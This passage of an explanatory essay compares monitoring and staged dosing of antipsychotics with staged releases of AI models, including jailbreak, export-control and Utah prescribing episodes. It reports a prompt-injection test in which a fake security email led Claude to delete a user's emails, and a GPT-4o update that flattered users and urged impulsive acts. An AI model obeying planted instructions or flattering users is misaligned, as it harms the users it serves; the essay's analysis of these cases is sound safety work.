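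| High blood pressure | Exercise and less salt, then blood pressure tablets |
| Weight up by 3% | Intervene; above 3%, the guideline strongly recommends metformin, a diabetes drug that limits weight gain |
| Stiffness or restlessness | Lower the dose if it will still work, add a drug to counter the effect, or switch |
| Psychotic symptoms at week 12 | Review the drug, the dose and the talking therapy |

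### Side effects that patients feel, and those they don't

Patients notice stiffness, tremor and restlessness, so a clinician can often find these by asking, but they are easy to misinterpret. NICE warns that akathisia, the restlessness that antipsychotics can cause, overlaps with the agitation of the illness. A doctor who mistakes akathisia for agitation may raise the dose and make the restlessness worse. Patients may be too embarrassed to report other effects. Bhaduri and colleagues think young people are unlikely to mention sexual problems unless asked, and they suggest a self-rating questionnaire alongside the conversation. In the Melbourne risperidone study, McGorry and colleagues recorded possible prolactin effects, such as impotence or irregular periods, in only five patients, though the true number may well have been higher.

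A patient whose glucose, blood fats or prolactin are rising may feel well. Weight gain is easier to see, but weighing the patient can't replace blood tests. *Metabolic Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* points out that antipsychotics can also worsen blood fats, blood pressure and the body's response to insulin. Oddly, the NICE schedule includes a prolactin test before treatment but not in the routine follow-up tests.

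The silent effects are common. *The Effects of Antipsychotic Dose Reduction on Movement Disorders and Cardiometabolic Indices* (Liu, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 37% of people on antipsychotics have a movement disorder and 37% to 63% have metabolic syndrome. Metabolic syndrome is a combination of a large waist, high blood pressure, and abnormal glucose and blood fats that raises the risk of heart disease. Bhaduri and colleagues estimate that people with early psychosis lose 13 to 16 years of life expectancy, which they attribute to physical illness rather than suicide. Smoking, inactivity and poor diet account for some of that loss, so the drugs don't explain all of it.

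### Weight gain on a low dose

The Melbourne study is a useful test of whether a low dose makes monitoring less necessary, since most of its patients stayed on 2 mg throughout. McGorry and colleagues had weights for 62 of the 63 patients who completed the first phase. Over the eight weeks, 41 of them (66.1%) gained weight, by an average of 3.9 kg, while 14 stayed the same weight and seven lost weight.

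For someone who starts at 70 kg, a gain of 3.9 kg is 5.6%, well past the German threshold for action. The study had no untreated group, and some of these patients may have begun to eat properly again as they recovered. Still, patients gained weight on the dose that kept movement problems mild. Raising the dose made little difference to weight gain. In the second month, the slow responders who went up to 3 or 4 mg gained 1.3 kg and those who stayed on 2 mg gained 1.0 kg, though each group had fewer than ten patients.

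The weight gain usually continues. According to a figure cited in *Co-prescription of metformin and antipsychotics in severe mental illness*, 80% of first-episode patients gain at least 7% of their body weight within three years of starting a second-generation antipsychotic.

Lowering the dose later does not undo much of this. Liu and colleagues followed 293 people from HAMLETT, the Dutch tapering trial, for an average of 29 months. Each milligram taken off the daily dose, in olanzapine equivalents, went with a fall of 0.037 in body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). The average starting dose was 9.1 mg. On those figures, a person 1.75 m tall who stopped completely would lose about 1 kg:

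9.1 × 0.037 × 1.75² ≈ 1.0

This is an association, and it assumes that every milligram has the same effect. The randomised evidence is no more encouraging, as tapering did not change body weight in RADAR, a British trial of 253 people who had had several episodes. Preventing the weight gain, or stopping it in the first weeks, therefore matters much more than being able to reduce the dose later. AI developers who count on rollback face the same problem, because withdrawing a model prevents new harm but does not repair the harm it has already done.

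### Does acting on the results help?

Jackie Curtis, a co-author of the Melbourne manuals, led a 12-week programme in Sydney for young people who had just started antipsychotics. A nurse, a dietitian, an exercise physiologist and young peer coaches worked with each patient. The 16 participants gained 1.8 kg on average, compared with 7.8 kg among 12 patients at a similar service that gave standard care. In the programme group, 13% gained 7% or more of their body weight, compared with 75% of the standard-care group.

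The groups were tiny and patients were not assigned at random, so differences between the two services could explain part of the gap. STEPWISE, a much larger randomised trial in England, tested group lessons on diet and exercise in 414 people with schizophrenia or a first episode of psychosis and found no difference in weight after a year. NICE reviewed that trial in 2019 and kept its advice to offer a healthy eating and exercise programme. The Sydney programme may have done better because it was more intensive or because it began when the drug did. The benefit in an ordinary clinic would probably be smaller than 6 kg.

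Metformin has firmer support. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain* (Fitzgerald, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) concludes that it effectively reduces the gain, but criticizes treatment guidelines for usually reserving it until other measures have failed. Psychiatrists seem reluctant too. In the European survey *Schizophrenia treatment preferences of psychiatrists versus guidelines*, only 16% would have recommended metformin for a patient who qualified for it, while more than three quarters would have changed the antipsychotic. *Managing schizophrenia with affective, sexual, metabolic and substance-use comorbidities* reports that experts considered giving metformin preventively, but only 60% supported the proposal, short of the 75% required. So even when monitoring clearly shows weight gain, it does not determine how the doctor will respond.

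### Clozapine: a rare harm with a good test

Doctors hold clozapine back because it can cause agranulocytosis, a collapse in the white blood cells that fight infection. Roughly 1% of people who take clozapine develop the condition, mostly in the first 18 weeks, according to the Oregon Mental Health Clinical Advisory Group (2025). Agranulocytosis can be fatal, and it may cause no symptoms until an infection develops.

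A blood test can reveal the fall in time to stop the drug. In the Australian scheme that Bhaduri and colleagues describe, patients have a test in the ten days before starting, then weekly for 18 weeks, then every 28 days. Each result falls into a colour range, in billions of cells per litre of blood:

| Range | All white cells | Neutrophils (the main infection-fighting type) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
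| Green | Above 3.5 | Above 2.0 | Continue on the normal schedule |
| Amber | 3.0 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 2.0 | Test twice a week |
| Red | Below 3.0 | Below 1.5 | Stop clozapine |

Few harms in medicine are so well suited to monitoring. Doctors know what to measure, when the risk is highest and at what threshold to stop, and stopping usually works. An AI developer could set a gate this clear only for a harm with all of these features.

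Until 2025 the United States enforced the tests through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of legal conditions on supplying a drug. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and a pharmacy could not dispense clozapine until someone had reported the patient's neutrophil count. The Food and Drug Administration stopped expecting anyone to take part on 24 February 2025 (*Information on Clozapine*, 2025) and formally removed the programme on 13 June.

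The FDA (2025) reviewed 20 years of data and found that the risk from clozapine is greatest in the first months and never reaches zero. But it also found that doctors now understand the danger far better than they did in 1989, and patients and carers told its advisers that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug. The FDA still recommends the same blood tests, but it removed the system that blocked a prescription when a result was missing.

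Other regulators have changed the tests themselves. In July 2025 the European Medicines Agency recommended fewer tests after a year of uneventful treatment. Doctors need to follow only neutrophils, because they are a more specific marker than the total white cell count (European Medicines Agency, 2026). In August 2026 New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, announced that eligible patients could stop mandatory monthly tests after two years (Medsafe, 2026).

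A rough calculation shows that testing finds far fewer cases later in treatment. If 1% of patients develop agranulocytosis and all the cases fall in the first 18 weeks, weekly testing finds about one case per 1,800 tests. St Patrick's Mental Health Services' *Medication Safety Newsletter* (2025) cites a study of 26,630 clozapine users in which the rate of serious neutropenia, a dangerously low neutrophil count, had fallen to 0.001% a week by the two-year mark. At that rate, monthly testing finds about one case per 25,000 tests. The test is as accurate as before, but the condition is much rarer, and every extra visit gives patients another reason to refuse or stop the drug.

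Strict monitoring can also keep patients from getting a drug they need. The Oregon group reports that only a third of people with treatment-resistant schizophrenia receive clozapine. Removing the paperwork has not solved this. More than a year after the US change, Rubio (2026), in *Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination*, pointed to payment that does not account for the extra work the drug requires.

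### What clinics actually do

Outside the clozapine programmes, a missing test doesn't block a prescription, and tests are often missing. Khanna (2022), in *Monitoring of Patients Who Presented With First Episode Psychosis*, audited 21 patients of an early intervention team in England against the NICE schedule and found 51% compliance. The standard was strict, counting a check only if the team had done it at every required date, but a specialist team like this one should do better than most.

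Results elsewhere are worse. *Missed opportunities in early psychosis care* found that staff at a Ghanaian psychiatric hospital had requested or recorded blood sugar for 43% of patients at the first visit and for under 5% at each later one. Nearly two thirds of the patients were taking olanzapine, one of the drugs most likely to cause weight gain. By six months, 58% had gained at least 7% of their body weight. *Glucose and Prolactin Monitoring in Children and Adolescents Initiating Antipsychotic Therapy* found that 24.6% of young people starting antipsychotics had had a glucose test by 450 days, and 2.1% had had a prolactin test.

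A service can be well organised in other ways and still fall short on physical care. *Adapting the First Episode Psychosis Services Fidelity Scale in Asia* reports that when three assessors scored Singapore's national programme on 37 features of early psychosis care, it received top marks on 20 but a low mark for preventing weight gain.

Prescriptions also depart from the guidelines. RAISE, a large American study of first-episode care, enrolled 404 patients at 34 community clinics, all of whom had received six months or less of antipsychotic treatment. Medical Xpress' *Medications for patients with first episode psychosis may not meet guidelines* (2014) reports that 159 of them (39.4%) entered the study on prescriptions that the researchers thought might need changing. Only 8.8% of the 159, about 14 people, were on too high a dose. Far more were taking olanzapine (32.1%), an antidepressant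 with no clear reason for it (36.5%) or more than one antipsychotic (23.3%). The clinics mostly kept doses within the recommended limits, and the problems were mostly in the choice and combination of drugs.

### Trials of whole programmes

Early psychosis teams offer much more than tests and careful doses, and the large trials have compared the whole package with ordinary care. The Danish OPUS trial assigned 547 patients to standard treatment or to two years with a team whose staff had small caseloads, worked with families and taught social skills. After two years, the patients treated by the team had milder psychotic and negative symptoms (such as withdrawal and lack of motivation), misused drugs and alcohol less, and were more satisfied with their care.

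RAISE then randomised its clinics, with 17 offering a programme called NAVIGATE and 17 continuing as usual. NAVIGATE combined guided prescribing, family education, individual therapy, and help with work or study. Its patients stayed in treatment for a median of 23 months, compared with 17 months for patients in usual care, and their quality of life improved more. Both groups went into hospital about equally often. Most of the benefit went to patients whose psychosis had gone untreated for less than about 17 months.

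In 2018 Correll and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials with 2,176 patients. Patients in early intervention services were 30% less likely to drop out of treatment and 26% less likely to be admitted to hospital. They also did better on every other outcome the researchers could combine, including symptoms, work and quality of life. Patients and staff knew who was receiving early intervention, which could have swayed some ratings but seems less likely to explain the whole pattern.

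Whether the gains last is much less certain. OPUS patients returned to standard care after two years, and by five years their advantage in symptoms and functioning had disappeared, though fewer of them were living in supported housing (4% against 10%). Danish researchers tested a longer programme by randomising 400 patients to five years of OPUS or the usual two. The longer version brought no clear advantage in negative symptoms, though standard care in Denmark may have improved by then. A five-year follow-up of RAISE was more favourable, but many participants had dropped out of contact.

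None of these trials can show what monitoring contributed. NAVIGATE had four main parts. Including or omitting each one gives 16 possible versions, and the trial compared only one of them with usual care. The difference between the two groups could come from one powerful part, from four weak ones, or from parts that work only together. Smaller caseloads and more attention from staff might also explain some of it.

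Researchers can separate the effects of the parts by randomising each one independently. Edwards and colleagues did this with 48 Melbourne patients who still had psychotic symptoms after at least 12 weeks in the service. Each patient received either clozapine or thioridazine, an older antipsychotic, with or without cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The table gives the number who reached remission at least once within 24 weeks.

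| | Without CBT | With CBT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | 4 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Clozapine | 7 of 14 | 6 of 11 | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Both | 11 of 25 (44%) | 10 of 23 (43%) | 21 of 48 (44%) |

The complete table suggests that clozapine accounts for the difference in remission and that CBT adds nothing to it, though the groups are far too small to be sure. CBT did seem to speed up the early improvement in negative symptoms. If the researchers had compared only the full package, clozapine with CBT, against thioridazine alone, they would have seen remission in 55% and 36% of patients and might have credited both treatments. With enough patients, the design they used can separate the effects of the two treatments, which is impossible in a trial of only the full package, however large.

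The case for monitoring therefore rests on narrower evidence. It is strong for clozapine and reasonable for weight, where clinicians can respond effectively to a bad result. For most other checks, they rely on the general benefit of finding diabetes or high blood pressure early.

### A trial of treatment in steps

The STEP trial, which McGorry and colleagues published in 2023, tested a sequence of treatments in 342 young people at ultra high risk of psychosis. Everyone began with six weeks of support and help with practical problems. Those who had not recovered were randomised to continue with this support or to start a fuller programme based on CBT. Anyone still unwell after that continued with CBT and was randomised to also take either the antidepressant fluoxetine or a placebo.

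In the STEP trial, neither step up produced more remissions than the alternative. About 13.5% of participants developed psychosis within a year, with no detectable difference between treatments. No group received every treatment from the start, so the trial can't show whether that is better or worse than adding treatments in steps. Starting gently spared some young people treatment they turned out not to need. For the rest, moving up a step helps only if the next treatment works better than continuing the current one, and STEP found no good evidence that it did.

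## How have new AI capabilities been released in stages?

Exposure has several parts, so a release can start low on one and leave another unrestricted. Developers and governments have limited each part at some point, including how much a model may do without a human checking its work. They have much less often used what they observed at one stage to decide what the next should be.

Developers may release a capability to a small group first for different reasons. In titration, whether the next stage opens depends on what people observe in the current one. In selection, the developer starts with users who need the capability most or seem least likely to misuse it, and later admits more of the same kind. In delay, the developer already plans a wide release but holds it back to give someone time to test the capability or prepare for it. If nobody named in advance a result that would stop the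 next stage, and no result ever changed the plan, the release probably wasn't titration. These labels are an interpretation, since the companies don't sort their own releases this way.

### Who has access

OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. In February the company published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), because it feared people would use the full model for spam and disinformation. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could use the first version, and each later one was stronger, though a few research partners got larger versions early. OpenAI and its partners looked for signs of misuse and studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could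 detect it.

When OpenAI published the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Titration depends on such observations, but OpenAI had not said how much misuse would have made it stop. Two researchers from Brown University had already released their own copy of the full-size model in August. The nine-month rollout looks mostly like a delay, and OpenAI could not have reversed any step, because anyone could download the weights.

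Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported the company's concern that the model might make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic gave access to organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, but not to the public. This arrangement is known as trusted access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Roughly 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access.

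Eight weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements first. Anthropic chose them because so many others depend on their code, and it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new organisations work in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

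The main result Anthropic reported from the first eight weeks was that partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, which is a measure of the benefit of access. The closest thing to a side effect was a backlog, because people could not verify, disclose and patch flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic responded by planning more help with patching, and at the same time it widened access as it had already planned. New partners had to meet conditions about their own security, but Anthropic named no result from the first 50 partners that would have kept new ones out.

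The release of Mythos Preview was therefore a good example of staging mostly by selection. The first users had a lot to gain, so limiting access to them lost less benefit than limiting it to a random group of the same size would have. The first stage was still very small, since its 200 organisations were at most about 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expects will need capabilities like these. The company has since moved from choosing partners to taking applications. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. By default, customers must let the company keep their data for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse.

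On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which outlines a staged release for the most capable models. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the two choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

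The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for the test and the voluntary framework. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the system is voluntary only in name. The public therefore knows how long the government's stage can last but not what a model must do to pass it.

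Officials tried a similar sequence before the framework was ready. In late June they asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview opened on 26 June to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies' participation, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which companies were participating. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike an order Anthropic had received two weeks earlier.

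OpenAI planned a broad release within weeks, and it said officials supported this unless the extra testing raised concerns. The administration reportedly wanted time for US intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals got the model (TechSpot, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). The White House then cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). The public release was set for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

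This was mostly a delay. It slightly resembled titration, since a bad test result might well have postponed the launch further. But the launch was reportedly cleared on the basis of the government's tests and talks, which officials could have conducted without giving the model to any company. The 20 companies got early access, but their experience was not reported to have influenced the decision.

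### What is unlocked

Anthropic has also released a single model's abilities in stages. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, so that security teams can use its full ability to find and exploit flaws.

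Much of the difference comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens. When a classifier detects a cybersecurity request that could be harmful, or a harmful answer, it stops Fable 5 from responding. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some innocent ones. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who finds a small gap in the defences will then usually get answers only to the harmless requests in the margin.

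How much of the model's ability the public gets therefore depends on the subject. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released later in the year, scored 74.6% and 75.3% on one test of scientific work, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Outside the restricted areas, users get nearly the whole model at once. Fable 5 launched with its dangerous abilities restricted, but it went to a very large number of users from the start, which Anthropic put at hundreds of millions.

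It is less clear what allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release of Mythos-level capabilities needed highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 seven days later. The release is easier to reconcile with that statement if Fable 5 counts as withholding the dangerous capabilities from the public instead of releasing them safely, though the time between the two was still short.

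The evidence for the release came from tests in which Anthropic's teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The Glasswing partners' experience could not have contributed much to this evidence, because they were using the model for the work that Fable's safeguards block.

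### A withdrawal and a return

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received a US government export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the order gave no details of the security concern.

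The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable.

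Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. If the claim is right, the technique gave attackers nothing they did not already have. Even then, officials could reasonably have worried that if outsiders had found a small gap within three days, they might soon find a larger one.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

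This was roughly titration downwards. After someone observed a problem, all access stopped, then resumed with slightly less unlocked. But in June nobody had agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn, and neither Anthropic nor the government could point to a published rule. A doctor who prescribes clozapine, by contrast, knows in advance to stop the drug if the patient's neutrophil count falls below 1.5.

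Anthropic has since proposed part of one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can others find the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first question. A shared score would make such disputes easier to settle. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases, but the proposal does not yet include the number most needed in a case like June's, the score at which a developer should withdraw a model.

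Use of the model was also limited when it returned. Until 7 July, subscribers on most paid plans could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay with credits. Anthropic gave no safety reason for this, and cost or computing capacity seems a likelier explanation. Still, a usage allowance looks more like a drug dose than any other control on an AI model does, because a developer could raise it in small steps as evidence came in.

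### What the model may do on its own

Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on any bad advice, an AI agent can act by itself. In August 2025 Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension that lets its model Claude click buttons, fill in forms and manage email. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the first testers were 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan who had joined a waiting list. The company asked for people whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

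Anthropic mainly watched for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In one test, a fake email from "the security team" told Claude to delete the user's emails, and Claude deleted them without asking. Across 123 test cases, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them.

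Willison (2025), a programmer and close observer of prompt injection, called even the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". A simple calculation supports him. If each attack has an 11.2% chance of success and the attacks are independent, a user who meets ten of them has about a 70% chance of falling victim at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.112)¹⁰ ≈ 0.70

However, these tests used an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend. In the normal mode, Claude asked before it bought or published anything or shared personal data. Users also chose which sites it could enter, and Anthropic blocked financial sites altogether. The pilot therefore started low in both the number of users and the authority Claude had.

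Anthropic said that before widening access it wanted to get the attack rates "much closer to zero". It opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025 and to all paid plans in December, and ended the beta phase in 2026. It published new measurements in November and with the 2026 release:

| Date | Who could use it | What Claude could do | Attack test | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
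| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Ask before high-risk actions | 123 fixed cases | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Largely the same | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 2026 | All paid plans, as since December 2025 | Approve its own actions, after a classifier checks each one | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 0% to 0.3%, depending on the model |

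Of the releases by AI developers described here, this one comes closest to titration. Anthropic named a measurement, said which direction it had to change, and widened access after it did. The company wrote in November that the improvements had informed its decision to expand.

The numbers are less reliable than they look because the test changed each time. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025, failed 16.7% of the time against the stronger attacks of 2026. That is about twelve times the rate Anthropic had published when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers. Changes in the scoring and in the model's settings may account for some of the difference, but the November figure measured resistance only to attacks that Anthropic had thought of by then. Anthropic gives a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8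 on another internal test, but the same caution applies because that test was built from known techniques.

A lower success rate per attack can also come with a higher total number of successful attacks. On the November test, the pilot's safeguards let through 10.7% of attacks on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the fall to 1.4% was about 7.6-fold. If users met attacks equally often, the expected number of successful attacks would be back at its earlier level once the group had grown from 1,000 to about 7,600 people. The Max plan very probably had more subscribers than that. Each user was safer after November, but total harm may have risen, a trade-off that doesn't arise when a doctor titrates one patient's dose.

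By the 2026 release, Claude could approve its own actions by default, and Anthropic had also moved to newer models. Because these changes came together, the company will find it hard to tell which one is responsible if successful attacks rise.

### Who checks the work

Utah is running the most clinical of these experiments, in a literal sense. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes treatment for mild to moderate acne. Adult patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It handles only treatments that go on the skin, and Nolla's clinicians take over if a patient needs anything else. The schedule comes from the company, as reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026):

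| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | None given |

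To move up a stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. It also sends the state monthly reports on how many patients it has treated and what happened to them, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. This design resembles early psychosis treatment. The system does the same task throughout, and only the supervision changes, in small steps. Each step has a minimum length and a condition that the company cannot waive on its own.

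The legal terms add another check. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes specific rules for 12 months and does not endorse the product. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm. But if Nolla moves up as fast as the schedule allows, it could spend about 40 of the 52 weeks in the least supervised stage. If the system then repeated a mistake in ten patients in a month, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that the 10% sample included none of those cases, unless a patient reported a side effect.

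Nolla's conditions also have weaknesses. Agreement with doctors shows that the system makes decisions like theirs, which is not quite the same as showing that patients do well. Serious reactions to acne creams are so rare that a pilot of this size would probably record none even if the system chose badly. The company also does not seem to expect surprises. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that Nolla had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that the pilot was "just a chance to do it live".

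Another Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, has stricter requirements. It uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, though not antipsychotics. A doctor reviews the first 250 requests before they go to the pharmacy, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement, which allows at most four disagreements. The next 1,000 requests go out before the review, and agreement must exceed 99%, or at most nine disagreements, before the company can move to monthly samples. The higher standard in the second stage makes sense because the doctor can no longer catch errors before they reach the patient. Nolla's required rate stays at 95%, even though its pilot covers new prescriptions.

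Nobody has yet had to test these gates in public, but a dispute over a third pilot came close. In that pilot, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter urging the state to suspend it immediately. State officials refused. They pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal. They added that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks.

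The reply is a fair defence of the first phase, because a doctor still made the final decision. It is less relevant to the risk of the later phases, which probably worried the board more. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, had already called the state's approach a flawed model for regulators. Officials promised to involve the board earlier in future, and they told KSL that board members had helped develop the Nolla pilot.

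### Titration, selection or delay

The releases compare as follows. "First stage" means the time before the first change in exposure.

| Release | First group | What people watched | Gate | Who decided | First stage | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Everyone, with the smallest model | Misuse, convincingness, detection | No stated threshold | OpenAI | 3 months | Delay |
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Flaws found and patched | Newcomers' own security | Anthropic, working with the government | 8 weeks | Selection |
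| Fable 5 | The public, with risky abilities blocked | Ways past the safeguards | No agreed threshold | US government | 3 days | Titration downwards |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | Government tests | White House clearance, on unpublished criteria | White House and OpenAI | 13 days | Delay |
| Claude for Chrome | 1,000 subscribers | Success of test attacks | Rates "much closer to zero" | Anthropic | 3 months | Titration, on laboratory results |
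| Nolla | 100 patients | Agreement with doctors, serious harm | 95% agreement, no serious harm, state approval | Utah and Nolla | At least 4 weeks | Titration, by design |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, lists staged access as a possible safety measure. Its examples are limiting access to vetted users (selection), expanding access gradually based on monitoring after release (titration), and not offering the model's weights for download at first (delay). The code does not favour any of the three, so a developer that does any one of them can say that it stages access, and signing the code does not commit a company to titration.

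Utah's pilots differ from the rest mainly in who decides whether a release can move to the next stage. Nolla and Legion published their conditions before the first patient signed up, and a state office has to agree that they have met them. With the Chrome extension, Anthropic designed the test, ran it and decided whether the result was good enough. Utah's conditions could be this precise partly because the task is so narrow. A doctor can check whether an acne prescription is right, but nobody can check a general-purpose model's response to everything that millions of people ask of it.

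Selection and delay can still be the better choice. If a capability is dangerous mainly because criminals could use it, giving it to a few randomly chosen members of the public to see what happens would be reckless, and giving defenders a head start is useful even if nobody learns anything from it. But selection makes the early evidence less informative. Apple and the Linux Foundation were unlikely to attack anyone with Mythos Preview, so their eight weeks of use without incident provide very little evidence about what would happen if anyone could use it. A doctor who gave a new drug only to the patients least likely to react badly would have the same problem when deciding whether to offer it to the others.

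## Do early stages of an AI release reveal harm?

Early stages reveal harm if someone has worked out what to look for and how to count it. For many of the harms people fear from AI, nobody has done both, so a small first stage can be falsely reassuring. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT passed its trial because users liked it, but it flattered them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

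GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described in much more detail how the company had built and tested the update.

OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data.

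Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before a launch, OpenAI runs fixed tests of ability and behaviour, checks for safety problems, asks experienced staff to spend time with the model, and tries it on a small number of users. For this update, the fixed test results generally looked good, and trial users seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

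OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to a few people's unease, and began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finishing the next day. By Sunday, feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

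OpenAI has since said that the launch was "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the release was premature, citing the lack of a sycophancy test. Willison (2025), in a blog post, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over the experts.

OpenAI had broadly followed the template, though. It tried the update on a few people and widened access because the results were good.

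### When approval rises with the harm

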